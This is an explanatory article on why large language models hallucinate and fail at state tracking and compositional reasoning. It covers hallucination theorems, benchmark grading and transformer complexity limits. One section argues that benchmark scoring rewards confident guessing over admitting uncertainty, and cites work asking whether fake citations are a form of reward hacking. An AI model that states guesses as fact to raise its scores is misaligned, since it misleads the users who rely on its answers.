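# Why large language models hallucinate, and how far their failures at object tracking and compositional reasoning come from training

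## What hallucination, object tracking and compositional reasoning mean

A large language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. These models write fluently on almost any subject, but they sometimes *hallucinate*, which means they present a plausible falsehood as fact or contradict the material they were given. They also make mistakes in *object tracking*, which means following things as they change. If a character in a story moves a key from a drawer to a coat pocket, a model may still say the key is in the drawer. *Compositional reasoning* means combining facts to reach a conclusion, and models sometimes fail to combine two facts that they state correctly one at a time. It is hard to tell how much training contributes to these failures, because missing information, the design of the network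 and too little computation at answer time can all lead to the same wrong output.

### How developers make a model and how it produces text

A model handles text as *tokens*, each roughly a word or a piece of a word. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) explains that the vocabulary, the list of possible tokens, is fixed before training, and that a separate program, the tokenizer, translates between text and tokens. Given the n tokens so far, the model computes P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₙ), the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a conversation as the same loop with the user's words inserted.

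The random draw is called *sampling*, and it is why the same question can get different answers on different tries. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers differ. Low values concentrate the probability on the most likely tokens, according to *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems* (2025).

The network that computes the probabilities is nearly always a *transformer*, which processes all the tokens in its input in parallel through a fixed number of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token (the model's *activations*), using the numbers for earlier tokens. Each token passes through the same number of layers whether the question is easy or hard, which matters for puzzles with many dependent steps.

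Training has two main stages. *Pretraining* adjusts a model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, to make it better at predicting the next token in a large body of text. The text ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff, which *A practical risk framework for large language model use* lists among the reasons for outdated answers. *Post-training* then turns the pretrained model into an assistant using example answers, people's preferences between answers, or rewards. At this stage developers can also encourage *abstention*, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know".

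Since OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, developers have trained many models to write out intermediate steps before the answer. This is *written reasoning*, or chain of thought. Each written step becomes input for the next prediction, so the model can use that partial result when it runs through its layers again. In *unwritten reasoning*, the model combines the facts or steps internally and outputs only the answer.

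### Why predicting text rewards plausibility

Nothing in pretraining marks a sentence as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanies a research paper, emphasizes this point, noting that the model sees only examples of fluent language and has to approximate their overall distribution. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Training therefore favors true continuations only to the extent that they are common.

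Suppose a model is completing a sentence that begins with an obscure person's name and the words "was born on", and its training text never gave the date. A date nearly always follows those words in ordinary text, so the prediction with the lowest expected penalty gives each day of the year a probability of roughly 1/365 and leaves almost none for "I don't know". This prediction is well *calibrated*, meaning that the probabilities the model assigns match how often it is right, because each date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being correct. But sampling from it produces a sentence that states one definite date without expressing any doubt, and that date is wrong about 364 times in 365.

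Models can learn spelling without this trouble because its patterns recur in every document. OpenAI's post compares the problem to labelling photographs of pets. Software can learn to label them "cat" or "dog", but no algorithm could learn to label each one with the pet's birthday. A *one-off fact*, which appears only once in the training data and follows no pattern, causes nearly as much trouble as a fact missing from the data. A theorem relates the share of such facts to the rate of false statements after pretraining.

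Training text also contains mistakes and a great deal of fiction. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of fact-checking research, notes that models absorb both without an explicit mechanism for telling truth from falsehood. But a novelist's invention isn't an error, and a sentence such as "She was born in Vienna in 1881" may be right in a novel and false in a biography. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) points out that readers fault Macaulay's *History of England* for departing from fact, but not *War and Peace*. It also reports the philosopher John Searle's view that the author's intentions, rather than any feature of the text, decide whether a text is fiction. If Searle is right, a model that learns from text has to infer the difference from clues such as a title page or the wording of a request. Studies of trained models' internals are needed to determine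 whether they represent fiction separately from falsehood.

So the same output can be a success or a failure, depending on what the model presents it as. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) points out that users often want ungrounded content in creative writing. An invented cardiologist is fine in a short story but is a hallucination in a list of specialists to telephone.

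### Contradicting the world and contradicting the prompt

Whether an output is false depends on what it is checked against. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) give the example of a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. A user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. The reply contradicts the passage, even though it is true of the real world. They propose that every test of hallucination specify a reference world that determines what is true, the part of that world the model can see, and a rule for resolving conflicts between sources. An output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard.

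Hallucinations that contradict the prompt are easier to check than those that contradict the world. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a news article reports that a company's revenue fell short of analysts' expectations, but the model's summary says the company exceeded them. Anyone with the article can see the error. Checking for a contradiction of the world requires outside evidence, as when a model without a source document names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. Many papers use *intrinsic* for contradictions of the prompt and *extrinsic* for most other hallucinations, though the meaning of *extrinsic* varies between papers.

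An answer can be true and still contradict the prompt. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hypothetical document that places the 2024 Olympics in Cape Town. The user asks where the games took place according to the document, and the model answers "Paris".

Bang and colleagues define hallucination more narrowly than most, as output that conflicts with the training data or the input. By this definition, a model with a 2023 cutoff that names Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Olympics is out of date but not hallucinating. The distinction helps developers because abstention can prevent a fabrication, but only new information can correct an outdated fact. It is much less useful to people who can't inspect the training data, which includes nearly everyone outside the company that built the model. OpenAI's post counts any confident answer that isn't true as a hallucination,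 a broader definition that is easier to apply to released systems.

Liu and colleagues also exclude "incentive errors", in which a model answers confidently despite internal uncertainty because training rewarded confidence. This exclusion fits poorly with their formal definition, which depends only on the claims in the output, because a confident wrong guess contains a false claim like any other. Incentive errors do differ from other false claims, but the difference is in what caused them.

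### An example of each failure

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three assistants for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and the year 2002. DeepSeek gave another title, from Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave a third, from MIT in 2007. All three titles are plausible for a researcher in that field, but none is correct. The years are also wrong, since the dissertation dates from 2001.

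Invented citations like these are often also *confabulations*. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reserves this term for outputs that are both arbitrary and incorrect. Shanahan and colleagues suggest recognising them by sampling the answer many times. A model that is making something up should produce answers with widely different meanings, whereas a model whose weights encode a wrong fact should keep producing the same one.

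*State tracking* means working out the present state of something after a series of updates, and *object tracking* is the case in which the updates move or change objects. The usual test is a text puzzle about boxes. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which seven boxes hold various things, including an apple in Box 0 and a peach in Box 1. Then a watch is put into Box 1, a jar is removed from Box 2, and the apple is moved from Box 0 to Box 1. Box 1 now contains the peach, the watch and the apple. A model that overlooks the last update leaves out the apple.

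If no instruction in the puzzle affects the box in question, the model can copy the answer from the opening description without tracking anything, so *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) sorts its results by the number of operations on that box. The puzzle gets harder when an instruction moves "the contents of Box H" without naming them, because the model then has to work out what was in Box H before it can update anything else.

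*Compositional reasoning* means reaching an answer by combining facts or steps that a model can learn separately. For example, a model may correctly answer that Hamlet comes from Denmark and that the capital of Denmark is Copenhagen, but answer "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) gives this error as typical. Researchers call the last question a two-hop question, and they call Denmark, the link between the two facts, the *bridge*. They usually count a fact as known if the model answers a direct question about it correctly.

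The *compositionality gap* measures this failure. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines it as the proportion of examples in which the model gets from x to f(x), and from f(x) to g(f(x)), but not from x to g(f(x)). Here x is Hamlet, f gives the country and g gives that country's capital. Percentages from different papers may not be comparable, because some papers divide by all the examples while others consider only those where the model answers both single-step questions correctly. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) does the latter in one of its analyses.

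### Four candidate causes

**Missing information.** Shanahan and colleagues describe a model that still names France as the football World Cup champion because its training ended before Argentina won in 2022. If an error like this disappears once the fact is in the prompt, missing information probably caused it. A person can type the fact in, or the system can use *retrieval*, which fetches documents by search or from a database and adds them to the model's input before it answers. A corrected answer isn't quite proof, because the model may have failed to recall a fact that was in its training data, and retrieval would correct that error without revealing its cause. Missing information can't explain an error in the boxes puzzle, where the prompt contains everything needed to solve it.

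A failure is a *limit of training* if different data, objectives or grading would remove it without a change of architecture. The data may contain falsehoods, or the right facts in too few contexts. The objective of predicting text rewards a plausible date even if it is wrong. If a test gives a point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an abstention, guessing scores better on average than abstaining. When two models share an architecture and differ only in training, and only one of them fails, this supports the view that the failure comes from training.

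A transformer's architecture may limit how well it solves a boxes puzzle, because each move can depend on the one before and the model has a limited number of layers in which to follow the chain. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) similarly argues that puzzles with more operations on each item are harder for standard transformers. The best evidence that architecture is the cause would be a proof that no setting of the weights can solve the task, or an experiment in which another architecture learns it from the same data while transformers fail under every training method tried. Poor *length generalisation*, the ability to solve longer instances of a task than those seen in training, is more ambiguous evidence. A model that learns from ten moves and fails at thirty may have too few layers, or it may have learned a shortcut that works for ten moves but not for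 thirty.

The sign of too little computation at answer time is that a model fails when it must answer at once but succeeds, with the same weights, when it can write out its steps.

These explanations overlap, and one failure can have several causes. Missing information explains why a model gets an unlisted birthday wrong, but we have to look at training to explain why it gives a date instead of abstaining. Architecture and computation are even harder to separate, because the fixed number of layers limits how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. If writing down the steps fixes a failure, the network did too little computation without them, but a deeper network, or the same one trained differently, might have managed without writing them down. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction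 between false outputs, attributing miscounted letters to a model that represents the problem poorly and wrong birthdays to data with no pattern to learn.

### Five kinds of evidence

Mathematical proofs establish what every model of a given kind must or cannot do, under assumptions that real models may not meet. In controlled training experiments, researchers train models on data they write themselves, often about invented people, so they know which facts a model saw and can vary one thing at a time. In studies of internals, researchers read or alter a model's activations. For instance, they may train a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a piece of information from the activations, though the model does not always use the information a probe finds. Tests of released models measure how often the failures occur in actual products, but outsiders rarely know what data those products were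 trained on. Records of systems in use contain errors that surfaced in real work, usually without a count of correct answers.

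## Proofs about false statements and the argument that grading rewards guessing

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that when facts follow no pattern, a calibrated model would state falsehoods even if every sentence in its training data were true. Its rate of false statements would be close to the share of facts that appear only once in the data. Tests of released models can't show this, because no real training set is entirely true.

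### How one-off facts reveal what the data lacks

Kalai and Vempala's example of a patternless fact is a post about who ate a tuna sandwich for lunch, where, on which day and why. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 such posts, and 500 of them report a lunch that no other post mentions. If we remove one post at random, the chance that its lunch appears nowhere else is 500 in 1,000. A new post from the same source is in almost the same position as the removed one, so the probability that it reports a lunch missing from the training set should be roughly one half. Statisticians call this probability the *missing mass*. The estimate goes back to Alan Turing, and its error shrinks roughly as 1/√n for a training set of n documents.

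A calibrated model has to give unseen lunches at least about as much probability as they have in real text, which here is one half. But it can't tell the true ones from the false, and for every lunch that somebody ate there are enormous numbers that nobody did. Nearly all of that half therefore goes to lunches that never happened. The paper's simplest bound, which holds for at least 99% of training sets, is:

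false-statement rate ≥ one-off share − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

If there are a million posts, each fact has a million possible falsehoods, and the model is perfectly calibrated, a one-off share of 50% guarantees a hallucination rate of at least 49.3%.

The proof makes the strong assumptions that each document contains at most one such fact, that every document is true, and that after training every unseen claim is equally likely to be true. The last assumption excludes anything a model could work out. A model can learn that someone eats the same lunch every day, and it can use a rule to make a comparison such as 572 < 120523. The theorem gives no reason to expect errors about either. It also doesn't explain invented citations, which are among the best-known hallucinations. Authors, universities and indexes all list the same publications, so few of them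 should appear only once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a network may have too little capacity to store every title accurately. In that case, a database would help even if it contained nothing beyond the training data.

Training experiments that vary the share of one-off facts have since largely borne out the predicted relationship, according to Kalai and colleagues.

### From generating text to judging it

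Kalai and Vempala's theorem covers only models that take no prompts and cannot abstain. With Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, they removed both restrictions in a 2025 paper and its 2026 version in *Nature*. They did so by relating generating valid text to sorting examples into two classes, a task that researchers understand much better.

Every plausible text belongs either to a set V of valid texts or to a set E of errors, and |V| and |E| are the number of texts in each. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to texts in E. The proof uses a hypothetical test in which each item is a text with the question "Is it valid?" Half the texts come from the pretraining data, which is assumed to contain no errors. The other half are picked at random from E, with every error equally likely.

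Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to label a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and invalid otherwise. That threshold is the chance that a random pick from E would land on any particular error. A text above it is one that the model produces more often than blind picking would. If err_iiv is the share of test items that this rule labels wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then:

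err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 is easiest to see when the rule accepts an error as valid. Errors are half the test items and are all equally likely, so each one makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. But the model generates each accepted error with a probability above 1/|E|, so that error adds more than twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

Rejecting valid texts is less directly linked to producing errors, because a model doesn't state anything false by giving a true sentence a low probability. Suppose the rejected valid texts make up 30% of the pretraining data, and therefore 15% of the test. A calibrated model also puts about 30% of its probability on texts below the threshold. Very little of that probability can fall on valid texts, because there are at most |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest must fall on errors, which brings err to nearly 30%, again twice the share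 of the test that the rule misclassified.

The term |V|/|E| is the allowance for valid texts below the threshold. It is tiny when wrong answers vastly outnumber right ones. On a true-or-false question it equals 1, which makes the bound useless, so Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for multiple choice.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the threshold and the share of real text that they make up. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. One way to adjust the model is to multiply the probabilities of all texts above the threshold by a common factor, then rescale all probabilities to add up to 1. The slope of the training penalty with respect to that factor has size δ, so whenever δ isn't zero, some adjustment of this kind would lower the penalty. A δ of zero is a weak form of calibration, since even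 a model that gives every text the same probability achieves it.

### Why birthdays and letter counts go wrong for different reasons

For a birthday that the training data never gave, there are 364 wrong dates and one right one. Since training carried no information about the date, Kalai and colleagues treat it as if chance picked the date only after training had ended. Accepting any given date as valid risks accepting a wrong one, and rejecting it risks rejecting the right one. The even split of the test makes those two risks exactly equal, so err_iiv is one half on average whatever the model does. For a calibrated model, and text that always names a date, the bound is then 2 × ½ − 2/364, or 99.5%. (|V| is 2 because "I don't know" also counts as a valid reply.)

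Now suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are the only mention of that person's birthday. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of further birthday statements will concern people whose dates the data lacks, and a calibrated model will get nearly all of those wrong. With N training examples, the full bound for arbitrary facts, which holds with 99% probability, is:

err ≥ one-off share − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

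With a billion examples and δ = 0, this comes to 18.9%, but with a million it is only 7.7% because the correction for chance is much larger.

The supplement to the *Nature* paper also describes a calibrated algorithm with an error rate of at most about 20.0% in the billion-example case, so the bound is nearly as high as it could be. The algorithm memorises every birthday it has seen. For anyone else, it abstains at the rate found in real text and otherwise picks a date at random. Its errors are therefore all on birthdays it never saw, and the number of birthdays seen once only indicates how many those are. A real network may also fail to retain a fact it saw once, which would add errors not included in the theorem.

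The same algorithm shows why adding more examples of "I don't know" to the training data wouldn't solve the problem. A calibrated model learns how often writers abstain, but writers abstain based on what they know, so their abstentions don't match the questions the model can't answer.

The 20% figure is an illustration. Even the real share for a commercial assistant would predict its error rate only if users asked about each person in proportion to how often that person appears in the data.

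Letter counting is different because the rule is the same for every word, so a good enough classifier could learn to separate right counts from wrong ones. OpenAI's 2025 version of the paper reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked for the number of Ds in DEEPSEEK, answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The right answer is 1. If err_iiv is still high on a task like this, the model must be poorly suited to it. Kalai and colleagues express this by replacing err_iiv in the bound with opt(G), the lowest misclassification rate possible with any setting of the model's weights and any threshold. When opt(G) is large, more data of the same kind can't help.

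The paper's example is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. Whether a sentence begins "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model predicts the next word from "out of" alone. It gives "her mind" the same probability after both openings, and likewise "his mind", so it errs at least half the time when the two openings are equally common.

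DeepSeek-V3 has a milder version of this limitation. Its tokenizer splits DEEPSEEK into D, EEP, SEE and K, so the model doesn't receive the letters one by one. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spells the word letter by letter and counts correctly. The 2025 paper concludes that, if the two had similar training data, R1 is the better model for this task. The comparison fairly convincingly rules out missing facts as the cause of V3's failure. It doesn't show that the architecture is at fault, though, because "poor model" covers both a network that can't represent the task and one that could but has the wrong weights. R1 had different post-training and does more computation before answering, and either could explain its success.

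Kalai and colleagues suspect that invented citations belong in the same category as letter-counting errors, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The theorem is consistent with this explanation but provides no evidence for it.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) claim that no language model can be free of hallucination, whatever its architecture, training or prompt. Their proof adapts Georg Cantor's diagonal argument. They number the models in a list and number all possible questions. They then define the right answers so that the answer to question 0 differs from model 0's, the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one question. If the right answer to each question also differs from the answers of all earlier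 models on the list, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

The proof is valid, but its correct answers are constructed only to contradict the models and have no connection with facts such as birthdays or court cases. Its definition of hallucination is also much broader than the usual one, because it counts any output other than the single correct answer, which would include "I don't know". In their discussion, Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their theorem doesn't apply to a model that can consult outside knowledge, such as a database.

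Being wrong about infinitely many questions may not matter much either. A model that failed on every question longer than a million characters would meet that description, and hardly any user would notice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that enough good training data can make the probability of hallucination as small as one likes, even where Xu and colleagues' result holds. The proof does not assume that language has structure that would let a model generalise from a small sample, so the data required may be far more than anyone could collect. It still shows that the diagonal argument does not make the errors people actually meet inevitable.

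Allowing a program to abstain changes the problem more fundamentally. OpenAI's 2025 paper describes a program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, sends sums to a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is of limited use as an assistant. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, considers formal theories rich enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply. For any such theory, a program that always replies, even if only with "I don't know", and is never wrong must abstain on some statements that the theory proves or refutes. This limit does not apply to simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition alone, where a procedure exists for deciding every statement. Imamura notes that these results do not estimate how often real systems hallucinate.

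A more serious challenge comes from Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, because their bound doesn't require calibration. They define a model's *innovation rate* as the probability that it outputs a statement absent from its training data. Let K be the largest possible number of facts and |U| the number of statements the model hasn't seen. Then, for any γ between K/|U| and 1, with probability at least 1 − γ:

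false-statement rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(γ|U|))

If there are a million unseen statements for every fact and γ is 1%, at least 99.99% of what the model newly asserts is false. More data doesn't help unless it lowers the innovation rate.

The extreme figure comes from the theorem's assumptions. A statement counts as a fact if it belongs to the source of the training data, and all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts, so a model has no basis for choosing among them. This fits birthdays missing from the training data, but a real model can add two numbers whose sum it has never seen. The theorem also doesn't refute the reply that a model can abstain. If "I don't know" occurs in the training data, saying it isn't innovation, and a model that only repeats training statements and abstains has an innovation rate of zero.

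Das and Srivastava tested their idea on simple word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, and the innovation rate closely tracked the hallucination rate. But their judges (human labellers and four language models) decided only whether an output could pass as a review, not whether it was true. Das and Srivastava also suggest that feedback on outputs could reduce hallucination while a model continues to innovate, and post-training is one way to supply that feedback.

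Other theorists have studied the downside of caution as a trade-off between validity and breadth. In their setting, an algorithm receives a stream of valid strings from an unknown language and has to produce new valid ones. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) describes an earlier algorithm, by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, that eventually stops making errors but covers less and less of the language. For broad classes of languages, a model that generalises has to either produce some invalid strings or miss some valid ones. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) finds a milder version of this conflict, in which errors can become rare without disappearing. Missing some valid strings is a defect in a theory of language learning, but it seems tolerable in an assistant, since nobody needs an assistant to be able to produce every true sentence.

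Kalai and colleagues' theorem assumes calibration, and a model can escape its lower bound on errors only by giving that up. Suppose a model states every birthday it has seen and abstains on the other 20%. It makes no errors, but its probabilities no longer match those of ordinary text, which would have named a date in the cases where it abstains. In the theorem's terms, δ is 0.2, and the lower bound falls from about 20% to zero. The model is miscalibrated only as an imitation of its training data, and its answers still express its own uncertainty well.

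Post-training can move a model in this direction. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and Vempala reprint, show good calibration before reinforcement learning and clearly worse calibration after it. But these plots cover only multiple-choice questions, and calibration over four letters is a much narrower property than calibration over everything a model might say. In a 2025 talk about the OpenAI paper, Vempala said there was no reason in principle why post-training couldn't reduce hallucination to zero. The 2025 paper limits the claim of inevitability to *base models*, which have had only pretraining. The theorem therefore sets no minimum error rate for commercial assistants, which have also had post-training.

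### Why grading might keep models guessing

If post-training could remove these errors, something else must explain why they persist. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. Most tests give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. The same is true of models with web search when the search doesn't settle the question.

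Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses L points. If the chance of being right is c, a guess earns c − (1 − c)L on average, while abstaining earns 0. Guessing has a higher average score than abstaining only when c is greater than L/(1 + L).

| Penalty L | Guess only if the chance of being right exceeds | Average score for a guess with a 60% chance | Average score for a guess with an 80% chance |
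|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Earlier versions of the American SAT used penalties of this kind. Kalai and colleagues propose also stating the penalty in the question itself, as in exam instructions. They call this an *open rubric*. Without it, a model has no information about whether the grading favors a best guess or a reliable answer, and developers can reasonably disagree about which penalty is fair.

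Nine of the ten benchmarks they surveyed, drawn from four popular leaderboards, give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale, but even there "I don't know" may score 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors scores 5 or 6. Ten is a small sample, and some of the benchmarks test programming or instruction following, where it is less clear what abstaining would mean. But the benchmarks are prominent, and developers advertise their models' scores on several of them.

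The ranking of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, depends on whether errors are penalized. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but a penalty of just 0.09 points per error would reverse the order. With a penalty of 1 point, o4-mini would average about −0.56 points per question and GPT-5-mini about −0.05. When both models were instructed never to abstain, GPT-5-mini was also more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%.

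Whether such scores *cause* models to hallucinate is a separate question. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, algorithms and finished models partly by their benchmark results, which is plausible, but they don't measure the effect on hallucination. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes a similar argument. It names both an inability to retrieve facts and an incentive to answer anyway, but doesn't separate the two by experiment.

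Kalai and colleagues did test whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a remedy that already exists. In February 2026 they gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The remedy was a consistency check, in which each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The table gives average scores without and with the check.

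| Model | No scoring rule stated, no penalty | Stated rule, no penalty | Stated rule, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under ordinary grading, the check reduced errors but lowered every model's score, so a developer who cared about the leaderboard would leave it out. With a stated rule, it raised every score, including at penalties of 3 and 9. The gains in the middle column call for some caution because the researchers used a different check there. The instructions forbade abstaining, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead. Changing the check is legitimate, since a model can adapt its method to the stakes only if the instructions state them, but the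 first two columns therefore test different remedies.

The results at higher penalties are less encouraging. The models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, and would have done better by abstaining on every question. Telling a model the penalty for an error evidently doesn't make it as cautious as the penalty warrants.

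Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, looked into why, using 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. The prompt stated how confident a model had to be before answering. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding one line that told them to reply with only an answer or the words "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. The abstention rate therefore depended on the prompt's wording and hardly at all on the stated threshold.

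Moon tested whether the small models ignored the threshold because they didn't know how likely they were to be right. The prompt gave a candidate answer and the probability that it was correct, then asked whether to submit it under the stated rule. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following the rule perfectly), the models averaged 0.04. So even a well-calibrated small model might keep guessing, because it doesn't apply the rule. Larger models do respond to thresholds, though not reliably. Moon cites a study by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when it needed only 10% confidence to answer.

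Training models on the rule itself has so far worked only in part. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B, a fully open model, to answer or abstain according to the stated threshold. A version trained on two thresholds did not follow new ones consistently. A version trained on four answered less often as the threshold rose, but it failed a test that Moon had specified in advance, mainly because its decisions too often disagreed with the rule used to train it.

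## Proofs about tracking changing states, and how trained models measure up to them

A puzzle about moving objects contains everything needed to solve it, so theorems about one-off facts can't explain why models get such puzzles wrong. Other theorists have asked whether a transformer could solve them, however well trained. The answer depends mostly on the kind of updates in the puzzle and whether the model may write down intermediate results.

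### Tracking as composing updates

Suppose three cups in a row hide a red, a green and a blue ball, in that order. If someone swaps the first two balls and then the last two, the balls end up green, blue, red. The same two swaps in reverse order give blue, red, green. So a model can't find the answer just by counting how often each swap occurs.

Following a thousand swaps one at a time takes a thousand steps, but swaps can also be combined. The first two swaps above amount to a single rearrangement, in which the first ball goes to the end and the other two move up. If the same two swaps follow again, we can apply that rearrangement a second time. A team of people could divide up a long list and combine neighboring swaps into pairs, all at the same time, then combine the pairs into fours, and so on. Eight swaps take three rounds, a thousand take ten, and a million take twenty.

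Mathematicians call a set of updates that compose in this way a *monoid* if it includes an update that does nothing. The monoid's *word problem* is the task of finding the single update equivalent to a given sequence of updates. A monoid can include updates that can't be undone, such as emptying a box, so monoids can describe the boxes puzzle as well as the cups.

### Why a fixed number of layers may not be enough

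A transformer works rather like the team, because each layer processes all the tokens at once. But a longer list needs more rounds of combining, while the number of layers is fixed. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* proves that a chain of n dependent updates needs at least log₂(n + 1) layers, assuming a layer can link a state only to the states it directly depends on.

The paper's toy experiment fits this formula well. Small transformers received lists of 128 numbers in 16 blocks of eight. Each number after the first block pointed to a position in the block before, and the model had to follow the pointers back to the start. The longest chains had 15 links, for which the formula gives four layers. Accuracy was 49.9% with one layer, 77.6% with two and 90.9% with three. Reaching 100% took four or five layers.

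The researchers then changed how attention works. If A is the matrix of attention weights, A² represents paths of two links, A³ paths of three, and so on. Their modified layer adds up all these powers, giving longer paths slightly less weight, so it can follow a chain of any length. With the same training, a single modified layer solved the task.

The assumption about links matters because some puzzles have shortcuts. With only two cups, the balls have changed places if the number of swaps is odd and are back where they started if it's even, so a model that can count the swaps doesn't have to compose them. To find out whether every tracking puzzle has such a shortcut, researchers compare transformers with *circuits*, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path.

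Two classes of problems are important here:

- *TC⁰* contains the problems that circuits can solve at a depth that stays the same however long the input is. Each gate may take a majority vote over any number of inputs, and the number of gates may grow as a power of the input's length.
- *NC¹* contains the problems that circuits can solve with gates of only two inputs, if the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. The rounds of combining swaps grow at this rate.

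William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer can solve only problems in the complexity class TC⁰ if the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in a class called NC¹, and so is tracking five objects through any sequence of swaps. David Barrington's theorem from the 1980s shows that this tracking problem is as hard as any in NC¹, so if one such transformer could solve it for sequences of every length, the two classes would be the same. With four objects or fewer, shortcuts based on counting exist.

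Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, but this still seems to be unproved. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), a November paper that introduces the StateBench test, assumes they differ. In the same month, AI systems settled several old questions in the field, including the similar-sounding VP ≠ VNP. Theorist Lance Fortnow's post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that Anthropic's proof of that result concerns algebraic circuits, which add and multiply, and does not separate the ordinary classes. Theorist Scott Aaronson's post *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) covers further lower bounds from that week, none of them about TC⁰ and NC¹, and predicts many more results, so the conjecture may not stay open for long.

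If the two classes turned out to be equal, this argument would no longer rule out a transformer that tracks five objects through sequences of any length.

### Composing two functions

Binghui Peng, Srini Narayanan and Christos Papadimitriou made a related argument about compositional reasoning in 2024 and suggested that failures at it may be a root cause of hallucination. Their main theorem does not depend on any unproved conjecture, but it covers only a single attention layer.

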